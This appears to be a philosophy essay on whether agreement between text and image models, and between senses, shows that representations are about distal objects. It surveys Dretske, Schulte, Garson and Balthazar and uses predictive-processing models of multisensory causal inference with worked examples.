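# Cross-modal convergence of representations as a test of distal content

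## Distal content and the problem of choosing among causes

Cross-modal convergence is similarity between internal states formed from different kinds of data. For example, someone who sees a cup and someone who only feels it can agree about its shape. Researchers have reported that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images arrange the same items in similar ways, though the size of the effect is in dispute. To explain this, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different data converge on one statistical model of reality.

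The reports bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind. Any system that perceives, or that learns to predict its inputs, has internal states that depend on those inputs, which depend in turn on things in the world. Are the states about the inputs, such as light, pixels or words, or about the dogs and chairs that cause them? Comparing channels seems to offer a way to find out. A channel is one causal route from the world to a system, such as sight, touch, text or photographs. If separate channels lead to the same structure, perhaps the best explanation is that they all track the same worldly causes. Judging that argument requires knowing what makes a state about one thing rather than another, which is hard to say even for one person looking at one dog.

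### A dog and the state it causes

Suppose that a certain state in a person's brain, call it DOG, occurs when she sees a dog. The content of DOG is what it represents, which determines whether it is accurate. If the content is *dog*, then DOG is accurate when there is a dog in front of her and is a misrepresentation when a fox in bad light sets it off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often treat the capacity for such errors as essential to representing anything. Smoke in a forest carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. A theory of content has to allow for the fact that a thought about dogs can be mistaken.

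Light reflects off the dog, the eye focuses it, and a pattern of activity forms on the retina, which triggers the representation DOG after further neural processing. The retinal pattern is the proximal stimulus, the input at the system's boundary. Content that concerns the dog is distal content. Every link in this chain is a cause of DOG, so anyone who holds that DOG represents what causes it faces the distality problem of explaining why it represents the dog and not the light or the retinal pattern, when these nearer causes covary with DOG at least as well as the dog does.

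Few people doubt that perception represents external objects rather than light waves or retinal images, and Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats this as a basic fact. Behaviour supports this view, since someone who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, and that action is directed at the chair, not at her retinal image. But philosophers lack a principle that delivers this answer without assuming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys the attempts to separate the causes that fix content from those that don't, and finds none that is generally accepted.

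One might hope to settle the matter by measuring which cause goes most closely with the state. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show why this is less promising than it sounds. Write D for "a dog is present", R for "the retinal pattern occurs" and S for "DOG occurs". They assume that R *screens off* D from S: once it is settled whether the pattern has occurred, the presence of a dog makes no further difference to the probability of the state. It follows that

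Pr(S | D) = Pr(R | D) × Pr(S | R) + Pr(not-R | D) × Pr(S | not-R).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the state's probability with the pattern and its probability without it. Since the pattern makes the state more likely, the average can't exceed Pr(S | R). As a made-up example, if a dog produces the pattern 90% of the time, the pattern produces DOG 95% of the time, and DOG occurs 1% of the time without the pattern, then the probability of DOG is 85.6% given a dog and 95% given the pattern. By this measure, the retinal pattern scores higher than the dog in this example, and it scores at least as high whatever the numbers are.

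The opposite conditional probability, that of the cause given the state, favors the dog over any single retinal pattern. Dogs produce different patterns on the retina when seen from the front, from the side and at dusk. Suppose that ten patterns, all equally common, can each set off DOG, and that a dog is present on 80% of the occasions when DOG occurs. Given DOG, each pattern has a probability of 10%, so a rule on which content is the most probable cause selects the dog. But this works only if "one or other of the ten patterns" is excluded as a candidate, because its probability is 100%. If foxes account for the remaining 20% of occasions, "dog or fox" also has a probability of 100%. DOG would then be accurate even when a fox set it off, so the rule would not count those cases as errors. Philosophers call this second difficulty the disjunction problem.

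Roche and Sober examined eight rules that read content off probabilities in this way, together with 240 combinations of them. Some of the rules handle the disjunction problem and some handle the distality problem, but none handles both. To pass, a rule only had to pick out the right content on one probability distribution, however unrealistic. Their result covers only theories that use just causal and probabilistic facts about perceptual beliefs, but it counts against the hope that a better correlation will solve both problems.

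Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, reach a similar conclusion using an example from neuroscience. Cells in the brain's fusiform face area respond to faces, but their activity normally depends even more tightly on activity at earlier stages of vision. A theory that assigns content by the strongest statistical dependence would therefore imply that these cells represent another part of the brain. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that content depends instead on what the state has the function of representing. But they add that if function determines content, it's no longer clear what correlation contributes.

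The distality problem is the question of why a representation is about an object in the environment at all. It is separate from the question of which properties the representation attributes to that object. For example, toads have cells that respond to worms, and philosophers disagree over whether the cells represent the worm as a worm, as food or as a small elongated thing that moves along its own length. Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that all sides in this dispute already agree that the cells are about the external object.

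### The same problem in text and image models

The problem is sharper for artificial networks because of how they learn. Most large language models first learn by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a sequence. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between this prediction and the actual next token. After very many adjustments, the model predicts text well. A vision model can learn similarly, by filling in hidden patches of an image, though many learn in other ways, such as by matching images to labels. A model trained on only one kind of data is called unimodal, and one trained on several, most commonly images and text, is called multimodal.

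During training, a network learns to encode each item as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Distances in this space are informative. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "country", "town" and "city", which may lie close together in a language model's space, while "income", "payment" and "costs" form a separate cluster. When researchers say that two models agree, they mean roughly that items close together in one model's space are also close together in the other's.

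Set beside the human case, the causal chains look like this:

- Person: dog → reflected light → retinal pattern → state
- Image model: dog → reflected light → camera → pixels → state
- Text model: dog → reflected light → human perceiver → sentence → tokens → state

The image model's chain is close to the person's, with a camera in place of an eye. One can ask of its dog-related states whether they represent dogs or merely certain arrangements of pixels. For the text model the rival candidates are tokens and their statistics, for instance the fact that "dog" tends to turn up near "bark" and "leash". In both cases the training procedure calculates its error entirely at the near end of the chain. Dogs affect the outcome only through the traces that they leave in pixels and tokens. (The same difficulty awaits predictive processing, the theory that the brain too perceives by predicting its sensory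 input.)

Unlike the image chain, the text chain includes a person who has to see the dog, or hear of it, and then write about it. A photographer also makes choices, but once the shutter opens, the light determines the pixels whether or not the photographer has noticed the dog. A sentence depends on what its writer noticed, believed and thought worth saying. Williams considers the suggestion that a model's states might carry information about coconuts through the word "coconut", and sees a serious hurdle in the fact that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. The word therefore correlates only weakly with the presence of the thing.

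Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), text preserves the relations among words, so a model can recover which words are similar and how they combine, but the content of the words is in readers, who acquire it through their senses. This follows Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models can meet the conditions for reference without a body. Part of the disagreement is over what those conditions are.

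### What might fix content

Theories of content fall into a few families, and each would handle the dog in its own way.

On causal-informational theories, a state represents what reliably causes it or what it carries information about, subject to some restriction that excludes the wrong causes. The arguments from probability challenge these theories most directly.

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, which comes from its history. A state represents what natural selection or learning shaped it to indicate, or to help the organism deal with. Flies feed a frog and retinal images don't, which is one reason to say that the frog's prey-detecting state is about the prey, as the later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

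Structural theories start from a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented. But almost anything mirrors something in this way, so most defenders also require that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains the system's success.

Interpretive theories, of which Daniel Dennett's is the best known, hold that a state has the content we assign to it when we treat the system as having beliefs and goals. They deny that there is a fact about content independent of this interpretation.

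The choice of theory matters for trained networks. On the teleosemantic view, a state's content depends on its history, and a language model is first trained by correcting its wrong token predictions, which seems to make its states about text. A structural theorist can appeal instead to the distances between embeddings, but then has to show that the model's success depends on how well these match the world and not just the statistics of language.

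### Two readings of the test

The proposal to use agreement across channels as a test of distal content can mean either of two things, and discussions of it tend to shift between them.

On the *evidential* reading, agreement is a sign that content is distal, but something else makes it distal, such as function or an exploited correspondence. A creature with a single sense might therefore represent distant objects perfectly well without any cross-modal agreement. Agreement can also mislead. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the states were *not* about distal things. Two models that represented only patterns in their own inputs might still agree, because those patterns have a common cause. Dogs, for example, affect both the pixels in images and the sentences in text. Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They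 argue that agreement between models is compatible with the modest claim that large datasets give rise to similar useful structures, and that it doesn't by itself fix what any state represents. Getting from agreement to distal content also requires a theory of content.

On the *constitutive* reading, access through several channels is part of what makes content distal. In the best-known version, Fred Dretske's, a creature's states have determinate distal content if the creature can keep learning new routes to the same object. Garson defends this proposal, and Schulte (2022) defends a rival in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*. If the constitutive reading is right, a system with one fixed route to dogs has no determinate distal content, so even a cleverer test could not uncover any.

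The readings also differ over where the channels have to meet. On the evidential reading, agreement between two separate systems is enough, and researchers measure this when they compare a text-only model with a vision-only one. The constitutive reading requires several channels to lead into one system and cause the same state there. Two unimodal models might agree perfectly and still not meet that requirement, because each receives only one kind of input. A multimodal model could meet it if a picture of a dog and a sentence about a dog cause the same state in it.

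## How several routes to one object could make content distal

Fred Dretske made the constitutive proposal in "Misrepresentation" (1986). He held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he wanted to explain how a purely physical system could get something wrong. He began with an organism that he thought was too simple to get anything wrong.

### One route to safe water

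Oxygen is toxic to some marine bacteria. These bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so a bacterium that swims along it moves away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may follow the magnet's field up into water that kills it.

The magnetosome misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water if its function is to indicate that direction, but if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it worked correctly and the bacterium was unlucky. Evolutionary history doesn't settle which function it has, because magnetosomes indicated safe water by indicating the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection for indicating a distant feature in this way is also selection for indicating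 the nearer one. In a passage that Garson quotes, Dretske concluded that a creature with only one route to an object has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

This first premise is disputable. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that many simple detectors are genuine representations, partly because treating them as representations helps to explain behaviour and allows for error. Other accounts of function also give distal content to a creature with one route. On Ruth Millikan's theory, content depends on what the system that uses a signal needs to do its job, and the bacterium needs oxygen-free water.

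Karen Neander instead uses the relation between means and ends to decide what a state represents. Toads' visual systems respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to worm-like objects, not the other way round, so on her view the toad's state represents the object. Schulte objects that this rule can make content too distal. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap only at red ones because they need potassium. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so the rule seems to imply that the toad's state represents potassium, which the toad can't see. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent surface properties. Garson notes that she must either change the rule or accept that these states can represent hidden properties.

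That problem concerns which distant property the toad represents, and it doesn't make the retinal image a candidate again. If Millikan or Neander is right, one route can be enough, and only the evidential reading of the test remains. Dretske's argument is persuasive mainly for someone who gives equal standing to the function of indicating a distant thing and the function of indicating its nearby sign.

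### A second route and the disjunction reply

Garson illustrates the next step with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either the pattern on the rat's retina or the sound at its ear is enough to cause the same internal state. So the state doesn't seem to be about the retinal pattern, since the sound causes it just as well, and for the same reason it doesn't seem to be about the sound. The snake is present in both cases, and Dretske claims that the state can therefore indicate the snake without indicating either signal.

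This is close to the earlier example in which ten retinal patterns could set off DOG, and it has the same problem, because "S1 or S2" has occurred each time R occurs. Dretske himself recognized that even if the bacterium could also find safe water with a light sensor, its state might still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

Adding more routes to an object doesn't help make content distal. If a rat has a hundred ways to detect snakes, its internal state correlates with a disjunction of a hundred signs of snakes. A theory of content is supposed to explain why no state could be about such a disjunction, so it can't simply assume this.

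### Learning new signs

Dretske's answer was that some animals keep learning. Suppose the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, so that the smell alone now causes R. It may learn more signs later. The list of signs is finite at any moment, but it changes as the rat learns, while R indicates the snake throughout. If R has a single content over that time, the snake is the obvious candidate.

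One could reply that R's content changes over time, perhaps from "this sight or that sound" to "this sight, that sound or this smell". Garson thinks that Dretske invited this reply by speaking of a time-invariant content, as though R also had a changing one. His repair is that content should mirror function. The mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's capacity for association recruits, and no mechanism that rats share has the function of producing R in response to a particular finite list. Any finite list is therefore the wrong content, even at a single moment.

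The repair creates a new difficulty. "Whatever stimuli the capacity for association recruits" describes proximal stimuli, and it stays correct for the rat's whole life. If content mirrors function, why isn't R about whatever fits that description? We can even spell out the description without mentioning snakes: a stimulus qualifies if it is one of the original triggers or has often accompanied a stimulus that already qualifies.

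Dretske's defenders can reply that the smell accompanied the sight only because snakes produce both, and that learning the association was useful only because snakes bite. Both points are true, but they concern what explains the association and what the rat gains from it, and Neander or Millikan could appeal to similar facts about an animal that has one sense and never learns. Open-ended learning rules out every fixed list of signs but not an open-ended rule about signs, so Dretske's defenders need a further principle to exclude the rule. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning and time-invariant meaning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

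The learning requirement also seems to exclude too much. Some perceptual systems are innate, and some psychologists think certain core concepts are too. If determinate content requires learning, innate states have none and can't misrepresent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988, though he still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how innate perceptual states could be about distant things.

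### Constancy within one sense

In Schulte's 2018 proposal, the variety comes from perception itself and requires no learning. When a tennis ball comes toward you, its image on your retina grows quickly, but the ball seems to stay about the same size. This is size constancy, one of several perceptual constancies. A constancy mechanism is whatever process in the visual system keeps the perceptual state the same when the input varies but the object doesn't.

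Schulte's example is the toad. An elongated object 1 cm high may cover 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is far away (about 29 cm, by trigonometry) and 32 degrees when it is very close (a little under 2 cm). The toad's cells respond in both cases. On some past occasions this response helped toads survive, which helps to explain why they have such a visual system. Schulte calls the kind of cause that produced the response on those occasions a *normal cause*. A small elongated object was present on all of them, but no single retinal pattern was. So the visual system has the function of responding to such objects, not to any particular pattern.

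The disjunction of all the patterns was also present on every occasion, so Schulte adds a *naturalness* condition, under which a perceptual state represents the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. He also adds an *immediacy* condition for cases where several natural causes remain. In the potassium example, redness and potassium are equally natural, but redness is the more immediate cause, so the toad represents redness.

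Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that having a constancy mechanism isn't enough to make content distal. He imagines animals whose ancestors all lived in unchanging light. An object of a given colour always sent the same light to their eyes, so the colour and the light were equally regular causes of the response that selection favoured. If their descendants moved somewhere with changing light, they might turn out to have excellent colour constancy. But the occasions that gave the response its function would still provide no reason to pick the colour over the light as its content. Balthazar treats this as a minor complaint that Schulte could answer by amending his theory or by accepting the result, but it shows that Schulte's argument depends on inputs having varied while the state was acquiring its function.

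### The exchange between Garson and Schulte

Garson has three objections. The first is that a constancy mechanism is just one way for many inputs to lead to one state, and Dretske had already described the general case, which includes signals from different senses. Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's argument for several routes, so it gives no reason to require constancy. Garson compares this to hearing an argument that knowledge requires true belief and claiming, on exactly the same grounds, that it requires *justified* true belief. Schulte could answer that he only set out to explain perceptual states, which belong to a single sense. Garson would still prefer the more general theory. This objection is fairly mild, since Schulte's account might be correct about perceptual states.

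Garson's second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, since Schulte adds it because his theory gives the wrong result without it. Dretske, by contrast, observes that some animals can learn new signs, and for those animals no finite disjunction is a candidate for the content. But if an open-ended rule about stimuli is still a candidate, as argued above, then Dretske's defenders also need a reason to prefer the snake to the rule. Naturalness is one obvious reason, but if they appeal to it, both sides depend on it.

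The third objection is that the immediacy condition doesn't address distality, because the toad's state is about the insect whether it represents a red speck or a potassium-rich snack. Garson seems right about this, but Schulte can concede it without giving up much, by keeping the condition as an answer to the separate question of which property the toad represents.

In his 2022 reply, Schulte argues that these criticisms fail and that Dretske's solution isn't viable anyway. He gives two reasons, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

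This solution faces an empirical problem because it works only where an animal can learn new signs of an object. Rats may learn new signs of snakes, but it is much less clear that a toad could learn to activate its worm-detecting cells in response to a smell, or that people could learn to see an edge in response to a new kind of stimulus. Yet the toad's and the human's perceptual states also seem to be about things in the world.

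A response function is a function of responding to a certain kind of cause. If learning can give a state new functions, as Dretske thought, then a rat that learns to use a smell may acquire the function of responding to that smell. Its response functions would change with each new sign, and they might only ever cover the signs learned so far. Garson can resist this by counting only the functions of mechanisms that the whole species shares. But Dretske proposed that conditioning recruits a state, within one animal's lifetime, to indicate the distal feature. It's hard to see why learning could confer that function but not the function of indicating the sign.

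### White surfaces and the brightest light

Balthazar's main objection is to constancy itself. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of how much light falls on the surface and the share that the surface reflects. A grey object in bright light can therefore send as much light to the eye as a white object in dim light. The visual system receives only the product, and it can't recover both factors without a further assumption.

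Balthazar illustrates this with two surfaces that fill a creature's view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is middle grey and reflects half. The creature's visual system makes whichever region sends the most light look white and scales the other accordingly.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
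|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

The first two rows show colour constancy. The light from A falls by half, but it remains twice the light from B, so A still looks white. Without the rule, A in dim light would look about as grey as B did in bright light. The rule produces an illusion in the third row.

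On Schulte's view, the creature's state represents white because a white surface was present on all the past occasions that gave the state its function, while the amount of light varied. But on all those occasions, one region of the light was also brighter than the rest. That is a fact about the proximal stimulus, and it isn't a disjunction of amounts. So the visual system seems to have the function of responding to the brightest region just as much as that of responding to the white surface. The immediacy condition then favors the brightest region, because the light is the more immediate cause.

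Balthazar argues from the chemistry of colour that whiteness is relational, as being the brightest region is. This answers the suggestion that the white surface is the more natural candidate for content because whiteness is a simple property of an object. A material often has its colour because its electrons absorb some of the incoming light. An electron absorbs a photon, a single packet of light, only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one. If the vacant levels are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts above the present one, the material absorbs light of about those energies and returns the rest, so its colour depends on the gaps between levels.

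One could instead point to the surface's overall disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. But many physical features can produce that disposition, including electron energies, molecular vibrations and structures about the size of a wavelength of light. The disposition therefore looks disjunctive, at least to philosophers who think properties with many possible physical bases are less natural. Balthazar concludes that nothing clearly makes the distal property more natural than the proximal one.

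Balthazar acknowledges that the two-surface creature is a toy example, but he thinks the point generalizes because realistic models of colour constancy also extract information from the incoming light. In one sense it must generalize, because if a state depends only on a system's inputs, all the inputs that cause it share at least the property of causing it. That property is too contrived to be a serious rival. "Brightest region" is one because it is simple. If a visual system also used shadows, depth and the colours of familiar objects, there might be no comparably simple property of the light. How much of human vision works this way is an empirical question that the toy example can't settle.

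Routes through several senses may have an advantage over routes through one. The sight of a rattlesnake and the sound of its rattle both cause the rat's state R, but it is hard to find a simple physical property that the retinal pattern and the sound share. Finding such a property is much easier within one sense. This is a better reason than generality for preferring Dretske's version to Schulte's.

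### What a test would have to look for

Neither theory strictly requires different senses. According to passages Garson quotes, Dretske allowed that an animal might have several routes because one sense picks up different signs of the same thing, and for Schulte variation within one sense is the standard case. Nicholas Shea's theory of content also requires varied inputs, but as a condition for representing anything at all. A system must produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about meets it.

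So a fixed input format is not the same as a single route. An image model receives every picture as a grid of pixel values, but a dog seen from the side and a dog seen from behind produce very different values. If both cause the same internal state, the model has something like a constancy mechanism. A text model always receives tokens, but "dog", "hound" and a description of something barking at the postman are different sequences of them. (Whether these are routes to dogs, or only to what people say about dogs, is a further question.)

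If training gives a network's states their functions, Balthazar's point about history applies to networks too. Suppose that every dog in a model's training photographs faces the camera in the same light. The model might later recognize dogs from behind, but that ability would have played no part in giving its state a function. To qualify on Schulte's account, the model must have been trained on varied views, and its success in training must have depended on treating them alike. A test of the finished network can show that it has the ability without showing that it has this training history.

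Dretske's version is more demanding because it requires that the system be able to keep learning new signs. A network whose weights are fixed after training can't learn new signs through further training, however many kinds of input it accepts. A network that receives only pixels could do so if it kept training, for example on photographs and then on drawings and thermal images. On this view, adding a microphone to a frozen image model would contribute less to distal content than letting the model keep learning from pictures.

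Balthazar's main objection suggests also checking whether the training photographs are varied enough to rule out rival causes. If every dog in them stands on grass, a patch of green pixels may be as regular a cause of the model's dog state as dogs are. Photographs of dogs on sand and snow would remove that rival, and changes of pose, lighting and breed would remove others. No set of photographs can remove every rival, because the model's state depends on the dog only through the pixels, so some property of the pixels always remains. With enough variety, that property may be so contrived that nobody would pick it out for any other purpose. Whether the state is then about dogs depends on whether something like Schulte's naturalness condition is true, which more photographs can't establish.

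## Common causes in predictive processing

Predictive processing suggests another reason to think that a representation is about the dog rather than a contrived property of the light the dog reflects. If the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input, a model that includes dogs may predict that input better than one that includes only patterns of light. The theory also explains why agreement between two senses could matter. When visual and auditory signals are correlated, a model with one hidden cause can predict them better than a model with two.

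### Working back from input to cause

Hohwy (2013), in *The Predictive Mind*, compares the brain to a person in a house without windows who hears a tapping sound. It might come from a woodpecker, a burglar at the lock or loose water pipes. To choose between these hypotheses, she can ask how probable the sound would be if each were true, which is the hypothesis's *likelihood*. That isn't enough by itself, because a machine that neuroscientists had designed to make exactly this sound would have a very high likelihood. She also needs the *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before she heard anything. Bayes' rule combines the two:

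Pr(hypothesis | sound) = Pr(sound | hypothesis) × Pr(hypothesis) / Pr(sound).

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the highest product of likelihood and prior. If she has come across many woodpeckers and few burglars, it's probably a woodpecker.

Nobody inside the skull does this arithmetic. According to predictive processing, the brain approximates the result by reducing its *prediction error*, the difference between the input it predicted and the input it received. Suppose that a brain expects a sound to come from straight ahead, at 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The sound registers 6 degrees to the right, but hearing is noisy, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. How far should the estimate move? Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, explain that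 this depends on *precision*, which is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The weight on the error is the precision of the signal divided by the combined precision of the signal and the expectation:

(1/64) / (1/64 + 1/225) = 0.78.

The estimate therefore moves to 0.78 × 6 = 4.7 degrees. If vision has a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, the weight for a flash is 0.98, and the estimate depends almost entirely on vision. Because the uncertainties here follow bell curves, this procedure gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

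A brain would need many such estimates, arranged in levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the errors travel back up. Higher levels track slower regularities. In Kiefer and Hohwy's example, a dog usually barks from its pen, but its owner sometimes takes it for a walk. A system that tracks only the dog will treat the moving barks as noise for some time. If it also tracks the owner, it can predict the change and give more weight to its errors while the owner is around. This hierarchy is a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce the system's inputs.

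The system can learn which causes to include without labels. In images of natural scenes, correlated pixels form edges, correlated edges form shapes, and correlated shapes form objects. A network that learns these layers of correlation can develop states that correlate with objects, even though its only input is pixels. Kiefer and Hohwy add, somewhat speculatively, that correlations among several senses could define objects in the same way, without tying them to any particular sense.

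### One cause or two

When a flash and a beep occur together, the brain can estimate where they came from more accurately by combining them, but only if the same event produced both. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) models an ideal observer who has to infer whether two signals share a cause. In the model, a single cause has one position, which each sense registers with its own independent noise, while two causes have unrelated positions.

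Suppose visual noise is 2 degrees, auditory noise is 8 degrees, the prior for location is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and the odds of a common cause are even. The flash registers at 2 degrees and the beep at 6. The flash alone is equally probable under a common cause or separate causes, so the comparison depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the beep.

If there are two causes, the flash is no guide to the beep. The beep should register around 0, with a variance of 15² + 8² = 289. If there is one cause, the flash places it at 2 × 225/229 = 1.97 degrees, with a variance of 4 × 225/229 = 3.93. The beep should then register around 1.97, with a variance of 3.93 + 64 = 67.93. For an expected position m and a variance v, the probability density of a beep at x is

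exp(−(x − m)² / 2v) / √(2πv).

At 6 degrees this comes to 0.0429 for one cause and 0.0220 for two. Since the odds were even to begin with, the probability of a common cause is 0.0429 / (0.0429 + 0.0220) = 0.66. The same calculation for other pairs of signals gives these results:

| Flash and beep | Density of the beep if there is one cause | Density of the beep if there are two | Probability of one cause |
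|---|---|---|---|
| 2° and 6° | 0.0429 | 0.0220 | 0.66 |
| −10° and 20° | 0.00007 | 0.0117 | 0.006 |
| 0° and 0° | 0.0484 | 0.0235 | 0.67 |
| 20° and 20° | 0.0484 | 0.0117 | 0.80 |

In the second row, a single cause would require the beep to register more than three and a half standard deviations from the location predicted from the flash, so two causes are far more probable. The last two rows both describe perfect agreement, but agreement at 20 degrees is better evidence of a common cause, because agreement is evidence only to the extent that it would be unlikely without one. Most events happen near 0, so two unrelated events would quite often both register there and would rarely both register near 20.

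The observer also has to estimate where the beep came from. If there is one cause, the precision-weighted average of the flash, the beep and the prior is 2.2 degrees. If there are two, the best estimate for the beep is 4.7 degrees, as before. Weighting these by 0.66 and 0.34 gives about 3 degrees, so the flash has pulled the estimate towards itself. In the second row of the table, the pull is only a little over a tenth of a degree.

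Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw brief flashes and heard brief bursts of noise at five positions and pressed buttons to report where each one was. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in how often people pressed each button. A rule of always combining the signals did far worse. A rule of never combining them also did worse, but by a much smaller margin, which makes sense because the best-fitting prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28. (With that prior, the signals at 2 and 6 degrees in the example would have a 0.43 probability of sharing a cause, not 0.66.) *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes the same pattern across many experiments, with vision's influence on where people hear a sound weakening gradually as the visual signal and the sound move apart.

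The model also explains a result from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people pointed to where a sound came from and said whether it shared a cause with a flash. When they said that it didn't, they tended to place the sound slightly farther from the flash than it really was. Körding and colleagues argue that this happens because people report one cause when noise makes the sound register near the flash, so the trials on which they report two causes are mostly those on which noise made it register farther away. Models in which the two signals simply attract each other don't predict this.

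These results show that people behave as though they infer causes, but learned habits might produce the same behavior. Brain imaging offers some evidence that the brain calculates the intermediate steps of the inference. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015) reports that activity in visual and auditory areas matched separate estimates of location, while activity in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, a later stage, matched the estimate for a single cause. Activity matched an estimate that takes both possibilities into account, separate causes and a single cause, only in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, which is later still. These findings make it more plausible that the brain follows something like the model's procedure, but they don't settle what the states involved are about.

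### What a common cause screens off

The flash in the example helps to predict the beep only because it provides information about the event that produced both. Before the flash, the beep could register almost anywhere, with a standard deviation of 17 degrees. A flash at 2 degrees narrows this to 8.2. But suppose that the observer already knows that the event is at 3 degrees. The beep should then register at 3 degrees, give or take 8, wherever the flash registered. The event screens off the two signals from each other:

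Pr(beep | event, flash) = Pr(beep | event).

Roche and Sober assumed the same relation between a retinal pattern, a dog and the state DOG, but here it holds between two effects of one cause. It holds only if the noise in the two senses is independent. If a turn of the head disturbed both senses, their signals would still predict each other to some extent after the observer knew where the event was.

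Screening off helps with the distality problem in a way that the strength of a correlation didn't. Suppose that you see and hear someone burst a balloon. Only a cause at the point where the paths of the two signals separate can both affect them and screen them off, and here that cause is the bursting balloon. The routes in Dretske's argument likewise separate at the snake. The light on your retina isn't a common cause, because it has no effect on what you hear. A prism in front of your eyes would shift where you see the balloon but not where you hear the bang. The person's decision to burst the balloon affects both signals but doesn't screen them off, because she could have been standing in various places, and the sight of the balloon would still help to predict where you hear the bang. Screening off works better across senses than within one, since two visual signals can also share a nearer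 cause, such as a smear on a pair of glasses.

### Dogs, trees and trogs

Gładziejewski, in *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*, uses common causes to defend the view that dogs, tables and chairs exist. His opponents point out that the visual system groups features by rules of thumb, such as that nearby or similar elements belong together. They conclude that these rules explain why we see the objects we do, whether or not those objects exist. With other rules, we might see "trogs", each made of a dog and a tree trunk.

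Gładziejewski's answer starts from Hohwy's view of *binding*, the process by which the brain assigns features such as a colour and a shape to a single object. Hohwy holds that the brain binds features when one cause predicts them best. For example, a brown patch and an outline may cross the visual field together, and both move if someone pushes the object. Once the object's position is known, the patch's position gives no further information about the outline's. A trog does badly on this test because the dog walks off and the trunk stays where it is. Arbitrary parts of a rabbit, such as an ear plus the tip of the tail, do better at first because they move together. But a model built from such parts needs several causes where the rabbit model needs one, and needlessly complex models tend to fit noise and predict less well. To predict that the parts will keep moving together, the model would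 also have to unite them at a higher level, which would amount to representing a rabbit.

Predictive processing provides a rationale for Schulte's naturalness condition, which favours the least disjunctive cause. A predictive system has a practical reason to prefer simple causes, because a hypothesis that lumps unrelated things together will predict poorly. But this reason bears on which hypothesis the system should form, while Schulte's condition concerns what a hypothesis is about once the system has formed it. One can therefore accept that the system should prefer simple causes without accepting Schulte's condition.

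Gładziejewski compares the brain's belief in objects to a scientist's belief in electrons. He draws on two traditional arguments for scientific realism, the view that the things in our best theories exist. The first is that the success of those theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. He thinks the same applies to perception, because a model that got the causes of its input badly wrong could keep its prediction error low for long only by luck. The second is that investigators who start from different assumptions end up with the same theory, which suggests that the world is shaping their conclusions. Gładziejewski sees one parallel in how people from different cultures share an understanding of physical objects, and another within a single brain, where the senses serve as separate channels of evidence and corroborate one another, as different experimental methods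 do.

He acknowledges limits to the parallel. More than one way of dividing up the world may keep prediction error low, and we may have ended up with one of them by an accident of biology. The world would also look the same if it contained only atoms arranged like a chair, and no chair. Another limit matters more here. Both arguments support the claim that a model is *true*, but they can do so only if the model already represents objects. If its states represented only patterns in its input, its success at predicting that input would not be a miracle.

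### Agreement on the wrong cause

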